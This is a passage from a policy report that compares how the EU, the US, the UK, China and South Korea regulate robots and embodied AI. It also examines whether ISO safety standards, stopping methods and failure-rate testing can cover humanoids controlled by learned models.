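| From 2 August 2027 | No change | None. The detector's duties would originally have started on this date. |
| From 2 December 2027 | No change | Rules start for listed uses such as employment, but not for the detector |
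| From 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation plus the new AI requirements, if the Commission is on time | Article 6(1) classifies the detector as high-risk, but its detailed duties come from machinery law |

The rules that apply from December 2027 matter only if the robot also performs a function in one of the high-risk areas they cover. The law firm Arthur Cox lists employment as one of those areas. If the robot's software also assessed how fast each worker picked items, that function could be high-risk in its own right.

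During the second, third and fourth periods, the company must still follow the rules on movement, supervision and braking, and an outside body examines the detector. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers that they must carry out a risk assessment even while official standards are missing.

The largest gap concerns the training data. Suppose the simulator rarely generated people crouching behind shelves, so the detector often misses them. The AI Act's data requirements would have given an assessor a legal basis for questioning the simulated scenes. Under the Machinery Regulation, the assessor can ask whether the detector works, but there are no explicit requirements for the data used to train it. A test with crouching people would reveal the problem if someone thought to include them.

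Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check a machine's safety. The regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A neural network's weights hardly fit that description, so an inspector could read the code that makes the robot brake for a detected person but couldn't find out from it why the detector missed someone.

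Robots that the company sold before January 2027 can stay on the market under the old directive. It is less clear what will happen to existing designs in August 2028. Under the AI Act's grace period for high-risk systems, a maker that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones until it significantly changes the design. The delegated acts might include a similar rule for machinery. If they do, the company could sell one robot in July 2028 and thousands more afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

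### The case for moving machinery

The European Union's legislators explain in recital 42 that applying both laws to the same machine might create overlaps, and that machinery is specific enough to justify its own approach. A company that builds a braking system already has to assess its hazards, document its design and prove that it is safe. A second law with its own definitions and paperwork could add cost without making the brakes better. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

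In a *Joint industry position* on the cybersecurity and AI provisions, manufacturers had also complained about timing, arguing that the assessment procedure can affect how they design a machine's software and that late standards left them too little time to adapt to the new cybersecurity requirements. Putting the AI requirements in machinery law lets the Commission write them for machines. A rule could, for example, specify how a detector should perform in dust or poor light, which a law that also covers medical devices and toys is unlikely to do.

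Supporters can also argue that the move preserves the substance of the AI Act's protections. The Commission is legally required to carry the Act's requirements over at a consistent level. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

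The change could even extend protection in Northern Ireland. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the article on machinery is the only part of the amending regulation that applies there, so the new AI requirements should cover machines sold there too.

### The unions' case against it

Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake manually. Nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC wants binding rules to ensure that such systems are properly tested, work reliably in real conditions and have effective human oversight, and that their failures can be traced.

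ETUC objects that requirements protecting workers, already written into law, have been replaced by ones that nobody has seen. It argues that standards cannot fill the gap because they explain how to meet legal requirements but cannot create them. It fears that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them. It also expects the uncertainty to hurt manufacturers, who don't know which rules they must design for. It wants the Commission to finish well before August 2028, publish a timetable with milestones, and involve unions and occupational-safety experts.

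The industrial workers' federation industriAll Europe, which represents seven million workers, opposed the move before it became law. Its *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter to the Parliament's lead negotiator, argues that the AI Act already let companies avoid duplication by including its requirements in their existing product assessments. The federation asked for a binding guarantee against weaker protection, a study of the effects on worker safety, and evidence that the old arrangement was a disproportionate burden. In a later statement about humanoids and other physical AI, it warned that some high-impact uses could escape stricter oversight.

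Both organisations also feared a narrower definition of "safety component". If the term covered only parts that a company described as safety features, the company could avoid the high-risk rules by calling an automatic brake a convenience feature.

### How much did the move change?

The unions are right that AI-specific safeguards will be missing until 2028, but the move to Section B is not the reason. The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for every Annex I product to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to the warehouse robot before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

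The move changed what happens if the Commission does nothing. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to the robot automatically on that date. Under Section B, they apply only if the Commission writes new rules in time and Parliament and the Council don't object. The unions' fears of delay and dilution are therefore reasonable, although neither has happened yet.

The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour overlap with the AI Act in areas including risk assessment, record-keeping and human control, so ETUC overstates its case when it says the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its criticism is much stronger on training data, and it is also right about standards. A robot that follows the AI Act's standards will be legally presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, but the Commission has yet to write those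 requirements.

The unions have the better argument on duplication, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 supports it. The legislators write in recital 37 that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it and lets companies combine their risk and quality procedures. For products still in Section A, the maker follows the product law's assessment procedure, which includes the AI requirements. Machinery makers could have done the same. The amending regulation also gives the Commission a new power to limit individual AI Act duties where a Section A product law already provides equal protection. Legislators could have used that power to remove real overlaps in machinery one at a time, while the AI Act still applied to everything else.

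The manufacturers have a point about administration. Assessment bodies for machinery would have needed a separate designation under the AI Act, and the two laws define a safety component differently. Both would have added work, but less than two full assessments would.

The Commission's original proposal seems to have been narrower. Its title, as industriAll quotes it, mentions amendments to the AI Act and aviation law but not to the Machinery Regulation. A document on IPEX, a database for the EU's parliaments, lists planned guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact. The transfer of machinery appears to have been added during negotiations, which may be why industriAll was still asking for a safety study in May.

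The final text addresses some of the unions' other concerns. industriAll had feared that personal protective equipment would leave Section A too, but legislators moved only machinery. The new definition of a safety component still includes anything whose failure endangers people, and Article 6(1b) confirms that this applies even when a company presents the system as a convenience. ETUC's forklift brake would clearly qualify, though it would still need to meet the outside assessment condition. The text contains no explicit guarantee against weaker protection. The closest equivalent is the Commission's duty to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, and Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act that they think falls short.

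## How do the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea regulate them?

In all four countries, robotaxis have the most specific rules and home robots have the fewest. Transport law covers robotaxis, workplace-safety law covers factory humanoids, and general product law covers home robots. Like European machinery law, these laws apply regardless of how much compute went into the model or whether it generates text. Only robotaxis normally need a public authority's permission before they start work, and in the United States, whether they need it depends on the state.

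| Machine | Main authority | Official approval before use? | Rule specific to this machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US** robotaxi | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration; state governments | No federal approval of ordinary designs. Some states require permits. | State rules. No federal standard for how well the software drives. |
| **US** factory humanoid | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | No | None as of 2025 |
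| **US** home robot | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Usually no | None as of 2025 |
| **UK** robotaxi | Department for Transport | Yes | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is phasing in |
| **UK** factory humanoid | Health and Safety Executive | Usually no. The maker checks its own machine. | General machinery law |
| **UK** home robot | Office for Product Safety and Standards; local trading standards | Usually no | General product law |
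| **China** robotaxi | Industry, police and transport ministries; city governments | Yes | National pilot rules and city regulations |
| **China** factory humanoid | Industry ministry for standards | No mandatory humanoid standard to approve it against yet | Nine mandatory standards proposed |
| **China** home robot | Industry ministry for standards; market regulator | Certification for some electrical goods | The same nine proposals, if it is a humanoid |
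| **South Korea** robotaxi | Transport ministry | Yes | Permits for automated vehicles |
| **South Korea** factory humanoid | Labour ministry | It must meet a recognised standard to work without a fence | A fencing rule for industrial robots. No humanoid standard as of February 2026. |
| **South Korea** home robot | Agency for Technology and Standards | Certification or a maker's declaration for many electrical goods | General product law |

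### Recalls instead of approvals in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, but it does not inspect new models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if a car turns out to be defective. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the standards mostly assume a human driver and that NHTSA uses its investigation and recall powers to evaluate automated vehicles. Waymo's flood recall, for example, came when its robotaxis were already in service.

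A proposed change to the federal brake standard shows what these standards measure. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the current standard requires a foot pedal, which is pointless in a car without a driver. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for cars that have no manual controls and keep the required stopping distances. Testers would measure the stopping distance of these cars from the moment the software sends the braking command.

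That is a sensible test of brakes, but the car trained in the dry-road simulator would pass it, because a brake standard doesn't test how software chooses the car's speed.

On 15 January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, known as AV STEP, that would have examined how companies develop this software (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). According to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), participants would have had to describe the simulations they used in training, the environments their vehicles were meant for, and how people would oversee them. Independent assessors would also have played a central role. In return, participants could have received exemptions from federal standards.

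NHTSA withdrew the proposal the same day it published the brake rule. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency concluded that few companies would take part. A carmakers' association had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and about how to divide responsibility between federal and state governments. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable.

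Low expected participation is a good reason not to run a voluntary programme, but it also supports the Council's position just as strongly. NHTSA says it is meeting the programme's goals in other ways, including wider and faster exemptions and simpler crash reporting. These changes remove obstacles for developers but don't require anyone outside the company to examine the simulator. The loss from withdrawing AV STEP was limited, though, because a company with a poor simulator could have declined to join.

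The U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, has since promised a more ambitious national AV strategy that will include "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, press release, 3 September 2026). A competency standard could in principle test whether a car slows down on a wet road. So far the department has only announced an intention, and a binding standard would still have to go through the usual process of proposal and comment.

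Congress is considering a similar idea for lorries. A House committee backed a bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), whose headline misleadingly suggests that the full House passed it. The bill would give the department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that an automated lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver, using a safety case (a documented argument backed by evidence). The SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill on automated vehicles in general, was still pending in another committee. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

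US states currently decide whether robotaxis may operate. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says some states require tests and permits while others prohibit vehicles without a driver. California, for example, requires one permit to put driverless cars into public service and another to charge passengers. A discussion draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would override many state restrictions and require a new federal standard. If state permit requirements ended before the federal standard was ready, robotaxis would temporarily face fewer checks than they do today.

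### American factories and homes

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers and does not approve machines. As of 2025 it had no standard specifically for robots and relied on general rules, such as those on guarding dangerous moving parts and cutting off power before maintenance. It could also use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

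To enforce that clause, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This is easier to show for a welding robot than for a humanoid, because factories have fenced off welding robots for decades but have very little experience with two-legged machines. The usual remedy of cutting the power is questionable for a humanoid, because it might then fall on someone.

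The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household robots. Companies can sell most consumer goods without any prior check, but some products, notably those for children, need testing by an outside laboratory. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the CPSC, which can seek a recall. As of 2025, the CPSC had no standard for household humanoids. It can write one, but the law requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and most companies comply with it.

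OSHA and the CPSC already have authority over many embodied AI systems other than vehicles, so Perlo and colleagues are a little too pessimistic when they write that it is unclear which American regulator would oversee such systems. They are more convincing about expertise. Consumer-safety laboratories currently test things like materials and locking mechanisms, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate embodied AI as well. For example, a laboratory that can measure whether a robot's elbow joint pinches a finger may have no way to estimate how often the robot fails to notice a toddler.

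The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) would do little about this. The bill would create an 18-member commission to review the country's competitiveness in robotics, its technological advantage over rivals, investment, recruitment and supply chains. Physical safety is not among the listed topics, but the commission could examine it under a clause that allows "any other matters" related to robotics. The bill defines robotics broadly enough to include any machine that senses its environment, processes what it senses and acts on it.

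U.S. senators from both parties introduced the bill on 4 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Like the vehicle bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. If it became law in December 2026, the commission's final report would not be due until about January 2029. The commission could only make recommendations.

### The UK's authorised self-driving entity

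Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally count as self-driving only after the Secretary of State for Transport decides that it can drive itself safely and legally, without a human monitoring it, in specified places and circumstances. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

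Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute and have enough money and competence for the role. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the self-driving test while it is authorised, including after software updates. If the company fails, the government can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Concealing safety information from the authorities can be a crime.

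Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat who can take over. While the car is driving itself, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. A robotaxi has no such person, so the Act requires a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" to oversee its journeys and deal with problems. One company can be both the entity and the operator. Perlo and colleagues say the two effectively stand in for the driver.

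A company authorised to run its taxis only on dry roads would have to ask the government to change the authorisation before running them in the rain. An official could then ask how it had tested wet-weather braking. An American company that certifies its own cars may never face that question at federal level. Authorisation does not guarantee safety, because an official could accept a flawed simulation. The process may also delay cars that are safer than human drivers. The continuing duty is probably the more valuable part of the Act, because it applies both before and after a car first meets something unexpected on a real road.

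The system is not yet fully in operation. In June 2025 the government said it planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

The Act applies only to road vehicles, and a company that sells a humanoid in Britain does not need an equivalent entity. Machinery regulations from 2008, based on the EU's old directive, require the maker to assess the robot's hazards before sale. If the robot works in a factory, the employer must also keep it safe to use, under rules that the Health and Safety Executive enforces. As of 2025, Great Britain had not adopted the EU's new requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour, though ministers can update product rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

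Perlo and colleagues consider the self-driving entity a helpful precedent for other autonomous machines. But they think it was easier to create for cars, because it built on existing motoring law, and that robots for home care or education have no such foundation. Parliament could transfer drivers' existing legal duties to a company, but there is no similar set of duties for household tasks like loading a dishwasher, which require no licence. Parliament could still copy the continuing duty by requiring one named company to keep a robot safe after each update. It would first have to define "safe" in a home, where it could not use the standard of a careful and competent driver.

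### What China has decided and what it has only proposed

China regulates robotaxis separately from robots. Since November 2023, four ministries have run a pilot programme through which carmakers can seek approval for highly automated models, and cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have their own regulations and permits. The government is drawing up many standards for humanoids, but most do not exist yet.

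The humanoid standards system of 28 February 2026 is a plan for these standards. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* reports that more than 120 institutions, companies and users helped to develop it. Its six parts cover common principles, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) calls the system a top-level design and says the committee would next develop standards within it, although Qazinform's headline suggests that the standards were finished.

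The computing part is the most relevant to learned models because it covers the full life cycle of data and the training and deployment of models. The EU's machinery rules currently contain almost nothing on training data, so if China writes detailed standards under this heading, it could have more specific guidance than Europe on how to train a robot. This part of the plan does not yet impose any requirements.

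In July, China's industry ministry sought opinions on planned technical requirements for humanoids in electrical substations and home-appliance factories, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026). These are promising because a standard for one kind of site can specify the hazards a robot will meet there. A draft guideline from August calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

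In November the ministry proposed an identity code for every robot, including industrial and service robots. ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) explains that the code would follow a national GB/T standard. Such standards are normally voluntary, but they become binding in practice when a regulation refers to them. An earlier scheme had already issued codes to more than 28,000 humanoids by May. If a robot dropped someone, the codes would help the authorities find every other robot with the same fault, though they would not prevent the accident itself. The United States has a comparable rule for drones, which must broadcast their identity and location.

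The most important proposal came on 2 December, when the ministry published plans for nine mandatory standards. Chinese law bars companies from making, selling or importing products that break a mandatory standard, so humanoids would effectively have to meet these standards to be sold there. Most news coverage focused on the ethics standard. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that it would require robots to identify themselves, bar them from encouraging emotional dependence and let users turn off the emotional mode with one touch. There are also proposed rules on consent to data collection, encryption of biometric data and permanent erasure of data when a robot is scrapped.

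Very little of the ethics standard concerns physical injury. The closest provision would require the user's explicit confirmation before any intimate physical contact. This addresses consent, but a robot could still injure a user by squeezing too hard during a hug the user had confirmed.

The other eight standards are more relevant to that problem. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists their subjects as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, protection of sensitive data, logging systems and device management. At least two of the nine standards therefore deal directly with physical safety, or three counting chargers, which can cause fires. Logging could help investigators after an accident. The published subjects do not show whether the mechanical standard will test how a learned policy behaves around people or only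 properties such as sharp edges and joint strength.

News reports also differ on how far the work has progressed. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) refers to draft standards that were open for consultation until 9 December. N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that officials were asking whether to start drafting and had not published a final legal text. N1's account is more plausible because a Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), also says the consultation was about plans for standards projects.

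Each project has 18 months to produce a draft. If work begins around the end of 2026, the drafts would be due in mid-2028, shortly before the EU's deadline for AI requirements in machinery law. The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among those drafting the ethics standard. They know the machines well, but they will have to pay to comply with any strict requirements they write.

China has gone further with export controls. Global Times reports that exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, and for specified joints, software and technology, from 29 December 2026. The commerce ministry says these items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Unlike the humanoid standards, the measure is final and has a start date, but it does not directly address accidents, and a licence would not show that a robot dog is safe around children.

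Separate guidelines from the science ministry tell researchers not to disguise a robot's non-human nature. N1 notes that they are not a binding product standard. The overall position in early December 2026 is therefore:

- **Published, but only a framework:** the February standards system.
- **Decided, with effect from 29 December:** export licences for some legged robots and related items.
- **Proposed:** the 100 standards by 2028, the identity code for all robots, and the nine mandatory standards.

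### South Korea's fencing rule

South Korea requires permits for automated vehicles on public roads, and its general rules for electrical and consumer products cover many home robots. Its rule for factories is unusually strict. Article 223 of its occupational safety standards requires employers to put a fence, normally at least 1.8 metres high, around any industrial robot that could injure workers while running.

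An employer does not need the fence if the robot meets a Korean or international safety standard that the labour ministry accepts. Collaborative robots, which are arms designed to share a workspace with people, can qualify by meeting KS B ISO 10218, the Korean version of an international standard for industrial robots.

Humanoids had no such option in February 2026. Neither Korea nor the international standards bodies had finalised a safety standard for them, Park Ji-hoon said in a talk that month reported by ZDNet Korea. Park is an adviser at the law firm Hwawoo and used to work for Korea's occupational safety agency. The existing standard covered fixed industrial robots and robot cells, the enclosed areas in which an arm and its tools normally work, so it did not fit a two-legged robot that walks around.

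This leaves employers with an awkward choice between two readings of the law. If a humanoid counts as an industrial robot, it has to stay behind a fence, which removes most of the benefit of a machine that can walk to the work. If it does not, the fencing rule may not apply. Park called the result a regulatory vacuum. An employer who chose the second reading would still have to assess the risks, and a fatal accident could lead to criminal charges against senior managers.

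On the first reading, South Korean employers must keep humanoids away from people until a standard exists, while American employers can let humanoids walk among people without one, as long as they follow OSHA's general rules. The Korean approach is safer for workers in the short term and gives manufacturers a strong reason to help finish a standard, but it may keep useful machines out of factories for years if the standard is late.

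Park said that accidents with industrial robots had killed an average of about three people a year in South Korea over the previous decade, and that the number had been rising in the last three years. These deaths happened despite the fencing rule, but the average doesn't show how much protection a fence provides, because it doesn't distinguish deaths where fences were missing from deaths where people had gone inside them to make repairs.

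Park expected Korean rules to follow the work of ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, and urged the committee to finish quickly. Article 223 would not need rewording, because its exemption already accepts international standards, but the labour ministry would still have to decide whether a particular robot complied. Park also noted that factories and homes have different levels of electromagnetic interference, which can make a machine malfunction. A humanoid that passed its tests in a living room might therefore need new ones before it worked next to a welding line.

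## Can robot safety standards cover machines controlled by learned models?

Robot safety standards can limit how fast a machine moves, how hard it presses and how close it comes to people, whatever software controls it. They are much less useful for judging whether a learned model will choose a sensible movement within those limits. Most are also based on the assumption that cutting a robot's power makes it safe, which is wrong for two-legged robots. The standard that South Korean employers are waiting for should correct that assumption, but it is not due until about May 2028.

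### From a hazard to a required failure rate

A robot's maker starts by listing hazards, such as crushing, cutting, electric shock and dropped loads. It removes what it can through design, for example by rounding an edge or fitting a weaker motor. For the hazards that remain, it adds protective functions, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. These functions depend on sensors, wiring and relays that can fail, so the maker must show that each function is reliable enough for the hazard it guards against.

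ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for this last step, grades protective functions from performance level a to level e. The engineer sets the required level according to how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Suppose an arm could fracture the skull of a worker who stands beside it all day. If the arm is slow enough to dodge, its stopping function needs level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. If it is too fast to dodge, the function needs level e, or less than one per ten million hours. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a broken sensor that stops the arm unnecessarily doesn't count.

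The function also needs enough room to work. A simplified version of the usual formula is

S = vₚ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + b

where S is the distance at which the robot must start to react, vₚ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, tᵣ is the reaction time, tₛ is the stopping time, and b is how far the robot travels while braking. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4. The person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3, so the function must trigger at 1.1 metres, plus a margin for sensor error. Nothing in this calculation depends on why the arm was moving, so it works as well for a learned controller as for a conventional program.

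### What the two main standards assume

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot itself and one for the finished application, which is the robot together with its tool, workpiece and surroundings. The revision also includes limits on force and pressure for contact with people, which used to be in a separate document. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the convenor of the responsible working group said the revision would make it easier for companies to integrate robots with confidence.

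The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, covers personal care robots such as household helpers, walking aids and machines that carry people. In June 2026, ISO listed a second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. It extends the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use, although the earlier draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment had no requirements for carrying people.

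| | ISO 10218:2025 | ISO 13482:2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The installer defines it before the robot starts work | The maker defines a type of service, such as fetching objects |
| Space | A workplace where the employer controls access and the arm's reach is known | Homes and other places where people may have no training |
| Stopping | The arm stops and its brakes hold it | The robot must come to rest without endangering anyone it is touching or supporting |

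A general-purpose policy fits badly into the first row. The installer of a welding arm knows what the arm will hold, but a robot that accepts spoken instructions might hold a sponge and later a bread knife. A contact force that is harmless with the sponge could cause a deep cut with the knife. The installer can base the assessment on the most dangerous object the robot might pick up or restrict what it may hold, but both options make the robot somewhat less versatile.

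None of three existing safety standards fully covers a balancing humanoid robot that carries boxes across a factory floor. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

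### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. A fixed arm can use either, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop is likely to make it fall.

Digit, a warehouse humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, collapsed onto a concrete floor at a trade fair and dropped its load, according to t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*. That version weighed about 65 kilograms. The new Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, the energy released is

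mgh = 129 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 1,000 joules

This is 25 times the kinetic energy of the moving industrial arm in the earlier embodiment gain example, and the robot can release it without walking.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the company's attempts to make its humanoid robot Digit stop safely. By its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell whenever communication with that controller failed. Agility later put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop gently, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even with these changes, Agility kept all its deployed robots behind barriers.

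A category 1 stop works when someone presses the stop button, but not when the battery fails or a knee seizes. On a fixed arm, the protective function can override the controller completely, because the brakes work without it. But a humanoid can't get down safely unless its balance control is working, so balance control becomes part of the protective function and needs the same reliability. Many recent humanoids balance using policies trained by reinforcement learning, so their protective function includes a learned model.

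Crouching also takes time. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1 m/s needs two seconds to slow down and crouch, with the same reaction time and approaching person as before. The formula gives 4.5 metres, four times the distance for the arm. In a narrow warehouse with blind corners, the robot often couldn't see a person from that far away.

Agility's Digit 5 can move out of the way, stand still or drop to its knees, depending on how near a person is (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes other designs. Germany's Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate, an American company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base so that the robot won't fall, but the robot can't climb stairs.

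Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot. That is mildly reassuring, but many of these machines have worked behind barriers, and one kicked a small child during a performance in China, according to the same article.

### What ISO 25785-1 would add

ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots, with any number of arms. The drafters chose this definition partly because the industry couldn't agree on what a humanoid is, according to Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3, quoted by ZDNet Korea.

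The working group's leader, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, told the magazine that the group aims to standardise the goal rather than the way to reach it. A maker could have its robot crouch, collapse inwards or do something else, as long as the maker showed that people nearby were safe. This is sensible while designs are changing so quickly, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the robot.

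ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule. By February 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning members had begun to comment on it. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it and that 89 member countries would then vote. Franklin calls the timetable fast for a standard, but Agility plans to offer early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and begin general sales by the end of that year. Its first customers will have to rely on the draft ISO standard, an American technical report that is also unfinished, and Agility's own safety evidence.

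The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A humanoid could meet it in a supermarket stockroom but would be outside its scope on the shop floor. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and it does not cover hazards from loads such as acids or molten metal. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into particular applications. A separate ISO working draft would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could eventually make the boundary between stockroom and shop floor less important.

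Companies that sell robots, including Agility and Boston Dynamics, are helping to write these standards. They have the necessary experience with robots falling, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements their own machines can meet. Perlo and colleagues still support industry-led standards as a way to provide clarity until legislation, which takes longer, is passed.

A study group at the engineering organisation IEEE spent 18 months examining what else humanoids need. Its report, published by IEEE (2025), concludes that most robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. The group's recommendations concern three subjects:

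- **Classification:** standards bodies should classify robots by their capabilities, behaviour and intended use. The group's chair, Aaron Prather, has suggested dropping the word "humanoid" altogether.
- **Stability:** they should develop tests of balance and falling, and measures that work in real time, such as tracking the centre of mass, as Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots* explains.
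- **Interaction with people:** robots should use standard lights and sounds to signal what they are about to do, and their appearance should match their abilities.

The last recommendation is also relevant to physical safety. Prather told t3n that people overestimate robots that look human and sometimes become less careful around them. A worker who assumes that a robot with a face has seen her may step in front of it. The report is a roadmap and contains no requirements, and a laboratory can't pass or fail a robot on a measure such as centre-of-mass tracking until someone sets a limit for it.

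### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a company wants to prove by testing alone that its robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent gives

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n hours with no dangerous failure, the hourly equivalent of the earlier bound for individual attempts. The table applies it to a fleet of 100 robots that each work 20 hours a day.

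| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | about 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | about 41 years |

Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if those hours included no dangerous failures, which the article doesn't claim, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 22,000 hours. The company would need 46 times as many failure-free hours to lower that bound to one in a million hours. Agility's earlier robots also worked behind barriers, so their hours are poor evidence of how well Digit 5 avoids people.

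A good robot can also fail the test. If its true rate is one dangerous failure per ten million hours, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one such failure in three million hours. After a single failure, the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim. A robot whose true rate is one dangerous failure per million hours has only a 5 percent chance of completing the three million hours without one.

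A large manufacturer could reach these numbers more easily. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate three million hours in 15 days. But the company would have to put the robots among people before it knew how safe they were, so the public or its customers' staff would bear the risk. Simulated hours could replace some of the real ones, but only if the simulator is accurate enough.

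Software updates make the problem worse. A company with 1,000 robots that installs a new model every month collects only about 600,000 hours on each version, at best enough to rule out a rate above five per million hours. It could argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies after a small update. That argument is reasonable for an isolated change to conventional code, but harder to make for a retrained network.

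### Failing with nothing broken

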